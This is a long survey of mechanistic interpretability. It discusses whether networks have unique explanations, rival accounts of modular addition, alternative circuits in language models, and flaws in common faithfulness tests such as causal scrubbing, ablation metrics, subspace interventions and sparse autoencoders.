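Several accounts of a network may remain after researchers have rejected the bad ones. This matters most to realists, because if a network has an organisation of its own, the accounts that pass the best tests should reduce to one, or to a family of compatible accounts. Pragmatists, and anyone who doubts that a general definition exists, can accept several unrelated accounts. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one set of values for its unknown quantities. Maxime Méloux, François Portet, Silviu Maniu and Maxime Peyrard borrowed the term in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to ask whether the usual tests in interpretability single out one explanation of a network.

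### Exhaustive searches of small networks

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough for a computer to check a large share of the possible explanations. One has two inputs, two middle layers of three units each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They listed every circuit in this network, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to interpret every unit in those circuits as a logic gate. An interpretation passed if each unit's activation always matched its gate, given the gates assigned to the units that feed into it. They also started with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for units that could hold the intermediate results. An assignment of intermediate results to units passed if its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1.

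| Candidates | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Computes XOR on its own | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Every gate matches its unit's activations | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Placements of two chosen algorithms | IIA of 1 | 159 |

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, most of the explanations in the last two rows are incompatible with one another.

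The problem got worse in larger networks. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation figures are underestimates because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement.

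Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and did not clearly change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected that a network trained on more gates would use its units more efficiently. Training until the error was very small also modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted.

### Why so many explanations pass

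Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and some of these conflict less than one would expect from the totals. One unit in the circuit can be read as a NAND gate, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, or as a NOR gate, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Its activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. The unit counts as NAND if one draws the line between 0 and 1 at −0.003, and as NOR if one draws it at 0.321.

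Both readings are correct, because the unit in effect counts how many inputs are 1, and each reading keeps part of that count. The search allowed only two-valued variables, so it could not find the count and reported these two readings instead.

Other interpretations differ only in a case that never arises on ordinary inputs. Two of the 24 agree on every unit except one in the second middle layer. In one interpretation, that unit is 1 whenever the NAND unit is 0, while in the other, the NOR unit must also be 0. They disagree only when the NAND unit is 0 and the NOR unit is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0. An interchange intervention could test this case by copying the NAND unit's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). The interpretations had to match activations only on ordinary inputs, so a stricter test would probably remove many of them.

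Some of the 159 placements may also be compatible with each other, which would make them less of a problem for realists. In the network with the 24 interpretations, two units pass the test for storing whether at least one input is 1. If both store it, the network has two copies of one result, and a good account could include both. The totals therefore overstate the conflict, though it is hard to say by how much without sorting the explanations into compatible groups.

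### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition gives a clearer test, because researchers have proposed several accounts of networks that learned it. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others studied small transformers trained on modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they found that the networks add by rotation, a method later researchers named the clock.

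Suppose the task is addition modulo 7, so 5 plus 4 makes 2. The network places the seven numbers around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, starting with 0 at 0 degrees. The number 5 is then at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Adding the angles gives 462.9 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9, which is the position of 2.

The network has the coordinates of the points but not their angles, so it has to multiply. The cosine of a sum of two angles is

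cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

In the example, this is (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 both score 0.62. A second circle, with consecutive numbers 102.9 degrees apart instead of 51.4, widens this gap. On that circle, 1 and 3 score −0.22, while 5 and 6 score 0.62. Adding the scores from both circles gives the correct answer a total score of 2 and every other answer at most 0.40. Nanda and colleagues found that networks used between three and eight such circles.

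Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a rival method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. For 5 and 4, the average is at an angle of 231.4 degrees. For 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, it is at 51.4 degrees, in exactly the opposite direction from the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on this line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network only has to identify which line the average is on, like finding the slice of pizza that holds a piece of pepperoni.

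The average can be on either side of the centre, so the network has to ignore the sign of the value. This requires an absolute value, which units that replace negative numbers with zero can compute easily. It doesn't require the multiplication that the clock needs.

The two methods always give the same answers, but the geometry implies that they differ in how clear those answers are. The average of 1 and 1 is on the circle, at a distance of 1 from the centre. The average of 3 and 6 is only 0.22 from the centre, where the lines for different answers are close together. A network using the pizza algorithm on a single circle should therefore separate the right answer from the others less clearly for 3 plus 6 than for 1 plus 1, whereas one using the clock should separate them equally clearly for both.

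The clock and the pizza are rival accounts of what a network does with any one circle, and researchers can test which is right. But Zhong and colleagues found networks that contained both kinds of circuit, so both accounts can be true of the same network. They also showed that training settings affect which kind a network learns.

### A procedure that covers both

Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* that clock and pizza networks carry out the same more abstract procedure. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

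This works because 91 is 7 times 13. A prime number can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use looser groups of numbers that are close together on a circle. In the example with 5 and 4, the numbers closest to the answer on the ordinary circle are 1, 2 and 3. On the circle with double steps, they are 5, 2 and 6. Only 2 is in both groups. This description doesn't specify whether the network located the answer on each circle by multiplying or by averaging.

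McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, including both clock and pizza transformers. In the first layer, almost every unit's activation rose and fell like a simple wave as the inputs changed. Replacing the units with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. The theory also predicts that the number of circles needs to grow only logarithmically with the modulus, and the networks closely matched this prediction.

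This last result is the better evidence for the remainder procedure, because it could easily have been different. The paper also proves that units pick out the looser groups, but it acknowledges that any unit that follows a wave satisfies that theorem. Finding waves is therefore only weak evidence for the procedure.

An earlier attempt to find a common algorithm failed. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed one for modular addition and related tasks, such as combining two reorderings of a list. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then found a different mechanism in networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions, based on exact groups like those in the remainder theorem. McCracken and colleagues think this supports their own proposal, but they did not test the many tasks between modular addition and reordering.

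If they are right, the remainder procedure is an abstraction of both the clock and the pizza, not a competitor to them. In the same way, checking one pair of objects and leaving the rest to the end is an abstraction of the fuller algorithm for hierarchical equality. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so changing the level produces a different interpretation of the same circuit. It argues that any useful notion of two networks having the same interpretation has to allow for this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise describes accounts based on single features and those based on circuits as compatible descriptions at different scales.

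Realists can accept any number of accounts at different levels, since these form a family. They would find it much harder to accept two accounts at the same level that conflict about the same part of a network and that no experiment could tell apart. Experiments can tell the clock and the pizza apart, so they are not such a pair.

### Different circuits in language models

The XOR networks may have many explanations only because they are tiny and do a single easy task. Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. But those layers had only three units each, and the task was still simple.

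Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The model had to complete each sentence with the correct one of two names, as in the example about Juana, Kristi and the mango. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4 per cent of the total, and both chose the right name every time with all other connections deleted. They shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 expected for two random selections of those sizes.

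Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single mechanism, but some of their other results point towards a shared one. When they deleted the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though more than 90 per cent of the second circuit remained. In a series of 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone gave the right name over 90 per cent of the time. Three of the 11 were enough for 87 per cent accuracy. Deleting any one of these three from the full model made almost no difference, but deleting any two reduced accuracy to about 31 per cent.

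Chen and colleagues reply that even these three connections are not essential. When they divided the task into its two sentence patterns, they found accurate circuits for each pattern that used none of the three. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a large network must contain very different circuits that give the same answers, because there are so many possible circuits that the contributions of some will add up to nearly the same total. But the proof concerns only which connections are sufficient, so it doesn't show that the circuits follow different algorithms.

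In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also compute differently. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) They used a copying task in which a model that has read A B C D should continue with D when it later reads A B C. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the words or word fragments were and running each search three times.

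The models seem to copy rare and common words in the same way, even though the circuits for the two had different connections. Connections that appeared in only one condition kept between 81 and 97 per cent of their benefit in the others, depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common words gave further evidence that the models handle both in the same way.

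Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to use one of two rules, copying from the text or answering from memory, depending on a cue. In the six transformers where direct experiments had shown that the rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function. Their conclusion covers only connections between whole components, so the models might still treat rare words differently within a component.

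These results suggest that Chen and colleagues' way of counting understates how similar the circuits are. Requiring a connection to appear in every circuit is a strict test if several routes carry the same information. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, whereas those common to most conditions recovered nearly all of it.

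A similar explanation may apply to single neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps to answer. In one, the intermediate step is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar, the villain. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This often made the model prefer the intermediate step to the correct answer, such as Simba to Scar. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

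Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, and in 4 of 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. It makes sense because the neurons' effects roughly add up, so several small groups can each tip a close decision even if they aren't separate mechanisms.

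How stable circuits look also depends on what they are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components stay much the same across examples of a task, while circuits made of single neurons do not. A count of different circuits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they do different things.

### What stricter tests would remove

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one in their networks. They also doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

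Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the network's behaviour has worked better. Chen and colleagues used one search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their combined connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to match the probability that GPT-2 gave to every possible next word. On a second task, this overlap rose from 11 to 34 per cent.

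Chen and colleagues think the stricter goal makes circuits seem more stable than they are, because it keeps connections that the task doesn't need. The objection is fair if the aim is only to explain how the model chooses between two names. If the aim is to explain what the network does when it reads the sentence, the stricter goal is better, because the looser one allows circuits that leave out much of the computation. But even under the stricter goal, the least similar pair of circuits shared only about a third of their combined connections.

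Méloux and colleagues suggest using more of the theory of causal abstraction, which would require an account to cover all the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. This would help only if alignment maps were also limited, since otherwise almost any algorithm fits the network. They also consider that a unique account may be unattainable, and give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. However, physicists can usually translate one formulation into the other, so a realist could treat them as two versions of one theory. A realist could say the same of two accounts of a network if someone can find the translation.

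### A decisive result

To settle the question, researchers would need to take networks that have learned many tasks and collect every account, at one level of detail, that passes strict tests. They would have to decide in advance which maps between network and account are permitted, and test each account on new inputs and under interventions. They could then merge accounts that differ only in their labels, and accounts that are all covered by a single simple account. For example, an account that counts how many inputs are on covers both NAND and NOR. The covering account has to be simple because otherwise the complete network would qualify, since it covers every accurate account of itself.

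Realists need each network to have a single best abstraction, and they would have that if only one account remained in network after network. But if two accounts remained, and any account that covered both was almost as complicated as the network itself, the network would have two equally good abstractions. We could then choose between them only by considering what we wanted to use the abstraction for.

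An exhaustive search of this kind is possible only in very small networks, so larger ones would require a theorem. The theorem would have to give conditions that researchers could check in a trained network and that guarantee that any two accounts passing the tests are translations of each other. The theorem about natural latents does something similar for variables that two observers use, but this one would also have to cover the algorithm that connects the variables.

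## Whether the tests in use can detect a bad abstraction

Counting the accounts of a network that pass a test is informative only if wrong accounts usually fail it, and partial criteria depend on this too. Researchers have tried most of their common tests on accounts they know to be wrong, or on networks that have learned nothing. Wrong accounts passed some of the tests, and other tests gave very different scores for the same account.

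### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a single procedure to replace researchers' ad hoc checks. An account of a network has to state which parts matter for a behaviour and what each represents. A computer then works backwards from the output, replacing each part's activation with its activation on another input. If the account says that the part represents some fact about the input, the computer picks the other input at random from those for which that fact is the same. If the account says that the part doesn't matter, the computer can use any input. It does the same for everything that feeds into those parts. If the account is right, the network should still do the task as well as before.

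In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the first two units record only whether the first pair matches. On an input that begins (0, 1), replacing their values with those from an input that begins (1, 0) therefore leaves the answer unchanged. A false account might claim that these units record only the first object. If so, values from any input that begins with 0 should also leave the answer unchanged. But the first pair matches in half of those inputs, so the network would be right only half the time and the false account would fail.

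Redwood Research tried the procedure on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. In the proposed account, two attention heads (parts that move information between positions) check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The score is 100 per cent if the network's loss is unchanged and 0 if the loss is as high as with shuffled labels. The account scored 88 per cent with details of how the first two heads work, 84 per cent with details of the third, and 72 per cent with both. With both sets of details, a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs, so an error had many more chances to show.

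The procedure also showed that a simple version of the usual account of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, was incomplete. That version recovered 35 per cent of a small model's performance. After several additions, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one, it recovered 86 per cent.

Redwood Research also described how false or incomplete accounts can pass causal scrubbing. If two facts always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part of the network represents. An account may also leave out a part that works against the behaviour. Scrubbing then removes that part's interference, so the remaining parts seem to explain more than they do.

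Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose a network trained on hierarchical equality uses only the first pair, and answers "same" if that pair matches. It is right on half of all inputs. Now suppose a researcher wrongly claims that it uses only the second pair. Scrubbing under this claim preserves whether the second pair matches but draws the first pair at random. The network is still right half the time, so the claim scores 100 per cent. Comparing each answer before and after scrubbing would reveal the mistake, because about half of the answers would have changed.

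A more serious gap is that the procedure allows researchers to rewrite the network in any form that gives the same outputs. Suppose a network N always gives the right answer, and A is any algorithm that does too. Researchers can then write N as A + (N − A) and claim that the part in brackets is unimportant. That part is always zero, so the account passes whatever happens inside N. This is the same triviality problem as before, except that the rewriting takes the place of the alignment map. Researchers can avoid it by allowing only rewritings that follow the network's own structure, such as splitting a layer's output into the contributions of its heads, but this restriction isn't part of the definition.

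Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote a few months later that he had been wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant. He would have been inclined to call an account basically correct if it scored 95 per cent, but he couldn't say whether a much lower score meant "mostly right" or "useless". In a later review, he wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. A commenter replied that the method had worked well on small networks, including those that learned modular addition. The method remains one of the strictest tests available, but it can be very slow on complicated accounts because it follows every path through them separately.

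### One circuit, many scores

Tests of circuits are usually less demanding. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing those activations with values that carry no relevant information, and check whether the behaviour survives. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the ablations used in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

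They then retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which other researchers had found in 2022 by studying how the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Its faithfulness score is

100 × (the circuit's preference for the right name ÷ the full model's preference for it),

where the preference is the difference between the numbers that the model assigns to the two names before turning them into probabilities. The discoverers reported a score of 87 per cent.

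| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole components | Single connections | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replacement | Average activation over similar sentences | Activation from one such sentence | Lower |
| Where to ablate | Positions the circuit specifies | Every position | Lower |
| Sentences in the average | About seven per pattern | More | Higher |
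| Arithmetic | Average the preferences, then divide | Divide for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100 per cent, and others scored below 0 because the circuit preferred the wrong name. The median well over 100 per cent is a particular problem because it comes from the test that best matches the discoverers' claim.

The circuit's score is its preference as a percentage of the full model's, and it can change a lot depending on whether the preferences are added up before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Adding up first gives 4 ÷ 4.5, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences,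 so its errors partly cancelled out.

Even when a model can no longer do a task, its score can depend on what replaced its activations. One of the other circuits Miller and colleagues tested helps a model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced every activation in the model with an average, the model was right about 33 per cent of the time, as if guessing. When they used activations from a sentence about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, because those activations pointed to the wrong sport.

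Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Two researchers could therefore find different circuits and both be right, provided they say which question they were answering. This reasoning doesn't cover the choice between averaging first and dividing first, because that choice doesn't change what the circuit has to do.

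A high score also doesn't show whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides separate statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is as small as possible. In two of the six published circuits it examines, removing 20 per cent of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

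### A swap that creates its own effect

Interchange interventions use only values that the network produces on real inputs, so they seem safer than ablations, but they can still put the network in a state that no input produces. This can happen when researchers swap a single direction instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a swap can make a direction look important when the network never uses it.

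In the simplest example, a network takes a number x and stores it in three units as (x, 0, x). The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the network returns x. The first unit is disconnected, so it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never does, because it is always 0. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

Now take 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and swap along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The units are (1, 0, 1) on the base and (5, 0, 5) on the source. The swap sets the sum of the first two units to the source's value, 5, and leaves their difference at the base's value, 1. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has carried variation from the disconnected unit into the dormant one, which activates a pathway that is normally inactive. As a result, the network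 behaves as if the first two units stored its number, although they don't.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the task with two names. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that records which name comes first. They searched in a block of neurons in layer 8 that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and also in the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its results. In the table, a drop of over 100 per cent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

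| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected from the output. A search can easily find a disconnected direction that varies with the order of the names and combine it with a dormant one. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the combined direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it genuine.

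Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say these effects are facts about how the network represents things and should not be called illusions. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

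They make the point with the three-unit network, where the third unit is supposed to be the genuine location of the number but fails the same check. After they removed its disconnected part, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5. This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If it is stretched back to full length, the swap gives 5 again. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because the output is a single number and only one direction in the three units can affect it. With or without the stretching, the check can't distinguish the illusory direction from the genuine one in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the three units can make the illusory direction play the genuine one's role.

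GPT-2 is a better test case, because the block and the residual stream are separate components that no rotation within one of them can mix. Wu and colleagues object mainly that the effect there is small. The direction changes 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of them right, which looks to them like a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one decision, so a shift of nearly half the model's preference matters even if the answer rarely changes. Both points are reasonable, but even if the effect is too small to matter in this case, the same mechanism could produce a larger one elsewhere.

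A simpler check is to swap the whole component and compare the results. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping the whole block in GPT-2 slightly helped the model, whereas swapping one direction within it hurt. The network does not produce that direction's effect on its own, because the dormant part stays the same when the whole state changes. The paper adds that looking for unusually large activations won't catch the problem, because the edit is never larger than the natural difference between the two inputs.

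This comparison takes little enough compute to become routine, but it can miss an illusory direction. In the three-unit network, swapping the whole layer also gives 5, so the illusory direction would pass. The comparison works best when a search identifies a variable in a place that otherwise seems to have no influence.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

The tests so far start from a proposed account. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are instead meant to suggest what a network's variables are. They rewrite activations as sums of a few dictionary entries, and training adjusts the dictionary until the sums are close to the original activations. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry most and try to say what those texts have in common.

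Reconstruction quality measures how much of the activations' variation the SAE reproduces. A small part of that variation can have most of the effect on the network's behavior, as it did in the study of a workspace in Claude, and a dictionary could miss that part and still score well. A close reconstruction therefore does not show that the dictionary's entries are the network's own variables.

Researchers therefore also check whether people, or other models, can interpret the entries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this check is any better. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same typical size. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the layer had dimensions, and the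 SAE kept 32 entries for each activation pattern.

To score 100 entries from each SAE, they had a language model write a description of each entry from examples. The language model then received texts with certain words marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the entry was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word had a different input every time. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

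A random network could do well without any training because the text it processes already has structure. For example, if the word "bank" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, random weights turn that list into another that is also much the same every time. An SAE can represent this second list more compactly by giving it a dictionary entry, and "the word bank" accurately describes that entry. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may also add some structure of this kind, but they leave open which explanation is right.

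The entries did differ in how abstract they were. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while most entries in random models still responded to only one word or a few. This measure is crude, since an entry could respond to many words for no good reason, but it is closer to what researchers want to know than the usual scores are.

The result shows that a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. The dictionary may well be correct about the little that a random network does, as the title of an earlier version of the paper suggests: *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The result doesn't measure how useful SAEs are on practical tasks.

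### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan measures thousands of points, so the signal at some of them will match the pictures by chance, and an analysis that doesn't correct for this can mistake those matches for real responses.

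The paper lists similar results for neural networks. Probes, SAEs, methods that highlight important inputs, and even causal analyses can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that has a margin of uncertainty and must perform better than specific alternatives.

Someone could train one SAE on a language model and one on each of 20 copies with random weights, then compare their scores. If training the model made no difference to the score, the real model would have only a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 copies, so beating them all would be fair evidence that the score reflects something learned. But it wouldn't establish any particular account of what the model learned. Someone who claims that Alpaca checks two price limits also needs to show that this account fits the data better than the midpoint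 algorithm does, as the original study did by running the same search for both.

The difficult part of testing an abstraction is choosing a baseline to compare against. A random network is an easy baseline to beat for a method that looks for complicated behaviour, but a search with a flexible enough alignment map can find an algorithm even in a random network. A trained network that solves the same task in a different way would be a harder baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also stresses identifiability, because more data can't help decide between two accounts that predict the same results.

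### Networks with known answers

The most direct way to calibrate a test is to run it on a network whose algorithm is known, such as a transformer that Tracr compiled from a program. Miller and colleagues used one that computes the fraction of characters so far that are x. Earlier researchers had tried three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network, and none had fully recovered the known circuit.

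The error was in the circuit used as the correct answer. One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if the test is to set it to zero, which destroys the information, but not if the test is to replace it with its value from another input, which changes nothing. The earlier researchers had used zeros to define the correct circuit and replacements to search for it. When Miller and colleagues used replacements for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly. Even though the program was known, which connections belonged to the circuit depended on the choice of ablation.

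Compiled networks are also unnaturally tidy, because the compiler gives each variable its own place. The small transformers in InterpBench, a 2024 collection, were instead trained by gradient descent, with a penalty whenever an interchange intervention gave a result that differed from the chosen algorithm's prediction. Their weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but the training may favour methods that rely on the same kind of intervention.

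*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a benchmark of four tasks and five models for comparing methods under the same conditions. One part tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that find variables. In the second part, distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than single neurons. The comparison favours distributed alignment search, which is told what variable to look for, but that advantage doesn't explain why SAE features failed to beat unprocessed neurons.

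*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which entries improved on these results. Combining several methods helped to find circuits, as did discarding components with unstable effects. Methods that used non-linear maps were substantially better than earlier ones at finding variables.

That second improvement is hard to interpret. The competition scored a method by changing the proposed variable and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. A sufficiently flexible map can raise this score by doing the computation itself, so the new methods may have found variables that linear maps miss, or they may have found better ways to control the output. The score for circuits has a similar limitation. It combines faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, which removes the arbitrary choice of a single size, but it still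 depends on the ablation. The competition applies the same rules to everyone, but its scores are flawed, so it can still rank the wrong method first.

A test that works on small or artificial networks also does not reliably work on large ones. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that descriptions of SAE entries scored much better for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap in the smallest Pythia models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Anyone who had validated the score on small networks would have wrongly trusted it on large ones. The subject matter also makes a difference, since other researchers found that SAEs extract more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

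Large trained networks also contain things that designers of test cases tend to leave out, such as spare components that take over when another fails, and parts that oppose the behaviour under study. Both can make the results of an ablation misleading. Compiled networks usually lack these complications, so they are good for ruling out tests that give wrong answers even in simple cases, but a test that gives the right answer on them may still fail on a large trained network.

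One way to find out would be to plant a known mechanism in an ordinary language model. Makou and colleagues did something like this on a small scale with their two-rule transformers. In a large model, the planted mechanism would sit among the ones the model had learned by itself, and researchers who didn't know where it was could try to find it. We still wouldn't know whether planted mechanisms resemble the ones that training produces on its own.

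## Whether faithful abstractions predict new behaviour and improve tools

Finding a planted mechanism would show that a method works, but people also want an account of a network to be useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good account should predict new cases, and Gao expects safety methods to last longer if researchers know why they work. The evidence so far supports the first idea better than the second.

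### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a mechanism found on ordinary prompts helps predict a model's mistakes on unusual ones. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. Researchers already had a well-tested algorithm for two of the five tasks, the two-name task that others had studied in GPT-2 and the price comparison from the study of Alpaca. They knew only part of the mechanism for the other three, which were recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and following an instruction.

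Huang and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. For each change, they collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured how well different methods could tell them apart. They used AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

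Their best method, counterfactual simulation, applies interchange interventions to each new prompt. In the task with two names, it checks the variable that records whether the answer is the first or second name.

1. The researchers use distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to find where the model stores this variable.
2. They run the model on a new prompt. Suppose it names Marco first and Giulia second, and the model answers "Marco".
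3. They copy the variable's state from this run into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model gets right. If one of these names Juana first and Kristi second, the model should now answer "Juana".
4. The score is the share of ordinary prompts on which the copied state has the predicted effect.

The copied state should work nearly every time if the answer "Marco" came from the usual mechanism, and should often fail if the model got there in some other way. This use of the method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt, but it would also give a high score to a model that had clearly stored the wrong position and answered accordingly.

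The table compares simulation with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives its answer. The figures for this method are for the best of four versions. The other is a linear probe that Huang and colleagues trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Simulation |
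|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names: names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Facts: different worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Facts: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
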